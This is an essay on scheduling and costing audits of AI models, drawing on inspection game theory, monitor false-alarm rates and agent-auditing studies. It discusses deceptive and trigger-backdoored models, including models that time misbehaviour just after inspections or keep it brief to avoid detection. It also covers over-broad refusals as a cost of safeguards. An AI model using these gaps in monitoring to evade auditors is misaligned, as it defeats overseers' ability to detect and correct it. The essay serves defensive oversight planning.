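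Some Munich passengers have a monthly ticket but leave it at home. Doubling the fine will not stop them forgetting it, so if the checks are halved, inspectors will find only half as many of them. Avenhaus reports that including such passengers makes no significant difference to the results for ticket checks. For an AI model, though, the misbehaviours that penalties don't deter could be the serious ones. Checking 1 use in 30 instead of 1 in 15 would raise the average number of triggered misbehaviours, up to and including the first inspected one, from 15 to 30.

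It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI model. The deceptive model that Hubinger and colleagues described acts to avoid being altered, so retraining might deter it. A model with a simple learned response to some event might have no preference about retraining.

### Announcing the schedule and keeping to it

An inspector can sometimes gain by announcing the probabilities of inspection in advance, but not the dates, and committing to them. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The inspector decides each time whether to inspect by using a roulette wheel or another random device that the other party can check.

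In the small game, the inspector would announce a 1/3 chance of coming in the first period. The violator's expected payoff is then 1/3 whether it violates at once or waits. Since the inspector could break the tie by announcing a slightly higher chance, the theory predicts that the violator will wait. Von Stengel proved the general version, in which the violator obeys the rule as long as any inspections remain.

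Here the inspector still has a 1/3 chance of using up the inspection in the first period, after which the violator acts freely. But the chance of a successful violation falls from 4/9 to 1/3, and the inspector never has to catch anyone. The violator's average payoff stays the same. The inspector benefits if even a caught violation does some harm, as it would in arms control or AI safety.

Commitment is essential because the inspector will be tempted to break it. If the violator is sure to behave in the first period, the inspector would rather save the inspection for the second. A violator who expects this will break the rules in the first period.

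If chance sets the period of the violation, the announcement makes no difference. The inspector still catches half the violations and prevents none.

### When the auditor does not know which kind it faces

An auditor will often be unsure whether a model responds to inspections. For the hidden yearly inspection, the random date gives a shorter average delay than the fixed mid-year date if the probability that the other party chooses its moment is above about 28 per cent. Below that, the fixed date is better.

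Splitting the budget between regular and random inspections seems a natural compromise. The table shows how it performs for an auditor who averages one inspection every 30 days, against a party that can see past inspections. The even split has a regular inspection every 60 days and random inspections that also average one every 60 days. In the last row, the auditor never inspects within 15 days of the previous inspection, then inspects at a random time, on average 15 days later. The brief act lasts three days and leaves no evidence.

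| Schedule | Average delay, start set by chance | Average delay, chosen start | Brief act at a random time: caught | Brief act at a chosen time: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 15 days | 30 days | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 30 days | 30 days | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Even split | 22 days | 38 days | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Quiet period, then random | 19 days | 30 days | 10% | 0% |

For lasting misbehaviour, the even split is worse than the regular schedule in both columns. A party that chooses when to start can do so just after a regular inspection, and under the split the next regular inspection is 60 days away instead of 30. The random inspections only partly make up for this. The split is worthwhile only against brief acts that a party can time, since regular inspections never catch those.

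Good records remove much of this problem. If every inspection covers everything since the last one, a brief act is as easy to find as a lasting one. Regular inspections then find misbehaviour with the shortest delay when an outside event triggers it, and do no worse on average than the other schedules when a party chooses the moment. The auditor might still want some random inspections for deterrence, but should add them without cutting any regular ones.

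The timing of past misbehaviour may also show whether the party being audited chooses the moment or outside events do. In nursing homes, standards slip just after an inspection, whereas misbehaviour with an outside trigger should be spread evenly between inspections. If the timing were random, at least eight of ten known cases would begin in the first ten days of a 30-day interval only about 1 time in 300. But this test needs ten known cases, which is far too many if each one is serious.

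### Inspecting the developer as well as the model

Outside auditors have begun to work inside AI companies. In March 2026, the research organisation METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors be present continuously or, where that is not yet possible, conduct regular reviews, with extra ones after important events.

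These visits examine the developer as well as its models, and a developer can always prepare for a visit it knows about. Charnock and colleagues note that a company that knows the date may curate documents or influence how staff behave. They add that unannounced visits are already standard in nuclear safeguards and food hygiene, and warn that a company that chooses when to invite reviewers may do so when it expects good results. An auditor could therefore reasonably check a model's records at regular intervals and visit its developer without warning.

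Illinois now requires large AI developers to have a yearly outside audit of their compliance with its safety rules. If that audit were the only check and fell on the same date every year, a lasting problem that began at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average.

Extra reviews after important events could shorten this delay considerably. The events that Charnock and colleagues list, such as a large gain in capability or a change to monitoring, mostly happen inside the company, so reviewers depend on the developer to report them. Auditors can start testing on the same day as a public event that might act as a trigger, without waiting for a report.

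## What audits cost in useful work

Audits take up reviewers' time, delay releases and raise false alarms. Developers also lose useful work when they refuse certain uses or withdraw a model. Each of these four effects depends on whether the model itself or outside events determine the rate of misbehaviour.

An audit can take far more of reviewers' time when the model sets its own rate of misbehaviour than when outside events set it. Suppose a person takes five minutes to review one use, and the auditor wants less than a 5 per cent chance that the audit finds no failure and one then occurs in the next 100,000 uses. If an outside event triggers the failure once in 1,000 uses, in the audit as in real use, about 3,000 inspections are enough, or 250 hours of work. If the model sets the rate, the auditor needs almost 700,000 inspections, or about 57,000 hours.

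Delay depends on how fast reviewers can work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. At that pace, people would need about 20 weeks to review 1,000 uses. AI reviewers are much faster. *MCAIR* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring agents, reports tests in which AI judges took about 1 to 3 seconds per record. At that speed, one judge could read 1,000 records in under an hour.

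Delaying a model's release gives testers little chance of seeing a rare outside event before the model goes out. If the event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any year, a three-month delay gives them only about a 2.5 per cent chance. Three months is a realistic delay. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released a public version of its Mythos-class model less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

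### Work lost at release

If an upfront audit stops a release, the developer gets no work from the model, at least until someone fixes it. Once a model passes, the developer gets the work even if the model later misbehaves. The table shows the share of 100,000 uses a developer should expect to get after an audit of 1,000. The last column adds a running audit that inspects 1 per cent of uses and permanently withdraws the model at the first misbehaviour it finds.

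| Rate of misbehaviour | Release stopped | Usefulness, upfront audit only | Usefulness, with running audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Trigger, 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Worst self-set rate, 1 in 21,700 | 4.5% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Trigger, 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At the worst self-set rate, usefulness is high only because the audit so rarely catches the model, which almost always goes on to misbehave.

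An evaluation that assumes this rate therefore underestimates safety but can greatly overestimate usefulness. A developer who plans on getting 95 per cent of the model's work should expect only 37 per cent if the model has a 1-in-1,000 trigger. If the trigger is very rare, the developer gets at most 5 percentage points more than planned.

The table treats a stopped release as a total loss, but most developers would try to repair the model. If the repair and a second audit take one month out of a year in service, a 63 per cent chance of a stop reduces the year's expected work by about 5 per cent. This assumes the repair succeeds, but the sleeper-agent experiments showed that training can leave a trigger in place.

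Repairs can also take up a lot of staff time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of roughly a month on changes to its training environments, a pause of several weeks in the riskier ones, and a rollback of three days of training. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures did not follow from an upfront audit like the one in the example, but they give some idea of what fixing a problem can involve.

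### Three policies for a model in use

Suppose people use a model 10,000 times a day, and a trigger appears in one use in 10,000. The developer has a recogniser, a program that looks for the trigger. It flags 90 per cent of the uses that contain the trigger and 1 per cent of the rest, or about 101 uses a day. The developer could inspect uses at random, inspect only the flagged ones, or refuse the flagged ones.

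| Policy | Reviewed per day | Refused per day | Misbehaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a random 1% | 100 | 0 | 100 on average, up to and including the first inspected |
| Inspect every flagged use | 101 | 0 | 1.1 on average, up to and including the first inspected |
| Refuse every flagged use | 0 | 101 | About one every ten days |

At five minutes each, 100 reviews take one person a full working day. Inspecting the flagged uses takes almost the same time as inspecting at random, but it finds 90 per cent of the misbehaviours instead of 1 per cent.

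Refusing the flagged uses needs no reviewers but costs about 1 per cent of the model's work. In general, the share of work lost is roughly

$$r+f$$

where *f* is the recogniser's false-alarm rate. Here *f* is 100 times *r*, so nearly all the refused work is sound, and a better recogniser would recover most of it. If the trigger appeared in one use in ten, even a perfect recogniser would cost a tenth of the work.

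A developer who only suspects a trigger can inspect the flagged uses at first and refuse them later if the suspicion proves right. Thirty uses that contain the trigger would take about a month to accumulate here. If the model misbehaves in none of them, then by the rule of three it probably acts on the trigger less than one time in ten. If a single misbehaviour could be catastrophic, the developer should refuse the flagged uses from the start.

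When nobody knows the trigger, the recogniser can't be used, and random inspection is the only one of the three policies available. The same is true when a model misbehaves at random at a rate it sets itself. *Hodoscope* (2026) can help somewhat with unknown triggers. It compares groups of uses and directs reviewers to behaviour that is unusually common in one group. For example, an auditor could compare this week's uses with last week's without guessing which event mattered.

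### Refusing a subject or holding back the model

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and a weaker model answering them instead. Holding Fable 5 back until the filters improved would have delayed it by "weeks or months". Anthropic was worried about people misusing the model, not about the model breaking rules on purpose, but users lose useful work to refusals in either case.

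Suppose biology makes up 2 per cent of uses and a better filter takes two months to build. Blocking biology loses 2 per cent of the work in those months, while holding back the model loses all of it. This advantage holds as long as the danger is limited to a subject that the filter can recognise. In August, Anthropic updated the filter and reduced the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent.

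Safeguards disrupt some users' work much more than others'. Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average at launch. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. A biologist could lose much of the model's value while most other users barely notice. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report the performance developers can rely on in practice as well as a model's peak score.

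Counting each of these refusals as a complete failure would overstate the loss, because the user still gets the weaker model's answer. If the weaker model can do 80 per cent of the tasks that the stronger one can, sending queries to it loses a fifth as much useful work as refusing them outright. False alarms have also kept falling. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests.

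Withdrawing a model also prevents useful work. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it for all users on 12 June when US export controls took effect, and restored it on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). About as much work was lost in those 19 days as would be lost by refusing 5 per cent of uses for a year. Some work was still lost after the suspension ended, because the improved filter introduced when the model returned flags harmless requests more often in routine coding. The export controls set the timing of the suspension, so a different inspection schedule would not have changed it.

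### Why most alarms are false

A developer can also have an AI monitor read every use for signs of misbehaviour, whatever the cause. Suppose the monitor has the same error rates as the recogniser, catching 90 per cent of misbehaviours and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of sound uses. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.0001}{0.9\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx\frac{1}{112}$$

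A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic examined its training environments and found that people had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

Even so, reading alarms finds misbehaviour far faster than reading uses at random. A reviewer has to read about 112 alarms to find one misbehaviour, compared with 10,000 random uses. At five minutes each, that takes about 9 hours instead of more than 800. Reading alarms is therefore worthwhile if catching one misbehaviour prevents harm worth more than about 9 hours of a reviewer's time.

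*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers respond to this kind of trade-off. The instructions valued a lookup at 3 minutes and a missed error at 10 hours, which made checking every line worthwhile only when the error rate was above 4.5 per cent. Almost every review checked either every line or none, and the switch between the two came near the break-even rate. An auditor who tells an AI reviewer that misbehaviour is very rare might get no checking. The experiment used one reviewer model on AI-written drafts, so other reviewers may behave differently.

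The problem is hard to see in benchmarks because harmful cases are far more common in them than in real use. If half the cases in a benchmark were harmful, 99 per cent of the example monitor's alarms would be true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids measures that depend on how common misuse is. It compares monitors by the share of harmful cases they catch while flagging fewer than 10 per cent of harmless ones. This comparison is fair, but in the example, a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would mean 1,000 false alarms a day and work for about ten full-time reviewers.

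It makes more sense to set the monitor's false-alarm rate by the number of alarms people can read. With one reviewer and 10,000 uses a day, the monitor can wrongly flag about 1 per cent of uses, or 100 a day. At Anthropic, people read about one flag in 2,000, so what they catch depends almost entirely on the automated filtering between the monitor and the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues note that the company had not extensively evaluated its automated summaries or its human review.

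False alarms affect upfront audits too. The example monitor would raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 uses of a sound model, so a rule that stops the release at the first alarm would almost always block the model. Someone has to check each alarm before stopping the release, which is easier when a trigger causes the misbehaviour. If the model always misbehaves when the trigger is present, a replay that preserves the trigger will show the misbehaviour again. A model that misbehaves at random once in 21,700 uses will almost never do so again in a replay, so the reviewer has to judge from the original record.

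### When the number of alarms reveals the event

A common trigger is an exception because it changes the number of alarms. On an ordinary day, the monitor in the example raises about 100 alarms, or one every 14 minutes. If an event makes the model misbehave in every use, the monitor raises about 9,000 a day, or one every 10 seconds. The auditor can then see within ten minutes that something has happened, without reading any of the alarms.

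Smaller events also show up in the daily alarm count. If false alarms are independent, their daily number will exceed 140 by chance less than once in ten years. An event that adds about 45 misbehaviours in a day, from less than half a per cent of uses, would reach that level. The count can also reveal a larger event that affects both the model and the monitor. If the monitor's recognition rate falls from 90 to 9 per cent, there will still be about 900 alarms.

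Counting alarms is almost useless for catching a model that misbehaves at a low rate that it sets itself. A model that misbehaves at random once in 10,000 uses adds less than one alarm a day to the usual 100, and the auditor would need about three years of steady records to notice the increase.

False alarms can also come in bursts, for instance when a software update changes what many uses look like, so people still have to read some alarms, though not many. If an auditor picks five alarms at random on an ordinary day, the chance that three or more are true is less than 1 in 100,000, while during the event nearly all five will be true.

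Reviewing every flag would be impractical. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them could take years. They suggest that governments treat a surge in flags that lengthens review times as a sign that they may need to intervene. The number of flags would give an earlier warning than review times, since it rises before the backlog builds up.

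### Measured costs of auditing agents

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), Zhang, Yang and Xu measured how much an auditor can save by inspecting fewer actions. They replayed 149 recorded runs, 81 of them harmful, of AI agents doing workplace tasks, and compared an AI auditor that inspected every action with one that inspected only selected ones.

| | Every action | Selected actions |
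|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Sound runs wrongly flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Inspections per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

Inspecting selected actions used 69 per cent fewer tokens than inspecting all of them. With the same number of tokens, an auditor could cover more than three times as many runs and detect nearly three times as many harmful ones. Selective inspection is therefore the better choice for a developer without the budget to inspect everything. A developer who has the budget, and for whom one missed act could do serious harm, should probably inspect everything, because that detects a larger share of harmful runs.

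Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a detection if the auditing model refused to give a verdict. Ignoring these refusals would lower the detection rates to at least 64.2 per cent for every action and 55.6 per cent for selected actions. The false-alarm rate is even less certain. It was 5.9 per cent on sound runs (4 of 68) but 24.2 per cent on a separate validation set. Even at 5.9 per cent, auditing a model used 10,000 times a day would produce about 590 false alarms daily.

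Token use also depends on how much of each record an auditor reads. In *MCAIR*, judging only an agent's final answer took about 1,160 tokens, while judging the full record took about 5,000. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), checking one record against eight separate policies took 241,100 tokens, but only 55,100 when an AI model first wrote a summary that could be used for all eight. Such a summary could help an auditor with a long list of suspected triggers. The saving was only about 7 per cent for five policies on a set of much shorter records.

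An auditor may use only a small share of the tokens in an audited task. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), auditing for privacy roughly doubled the tokens used per task, but the auditor used less than a quarter of them. Most of the increase came from the audited agent, which had more text to work through.

Prices vary widely too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detector that used about 1.67 million tokens and cost about $0.05 per run. At that price per token, inspecting every action in 10,000 runs like those of Zhang and colleagues would cost about $13 a day, far less than one human reviewer. Stronger auditing models can cost much more.

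Screening every use has probably become cheaper as well. In early 2025, the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first runs a cheap check of the model's internal activity, then a more expensive one. Understanding AI describes the saving from Anthropic's current filters as dramatic.

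Many developers will still find a thorough audit too expensive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing agents over many steps costs so much more than testing single replies that most organisations using agents cannot afford reliable coverage. Even a developer that can pay may wait a long time for results. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that almost no other developer could have searched records on that scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January.
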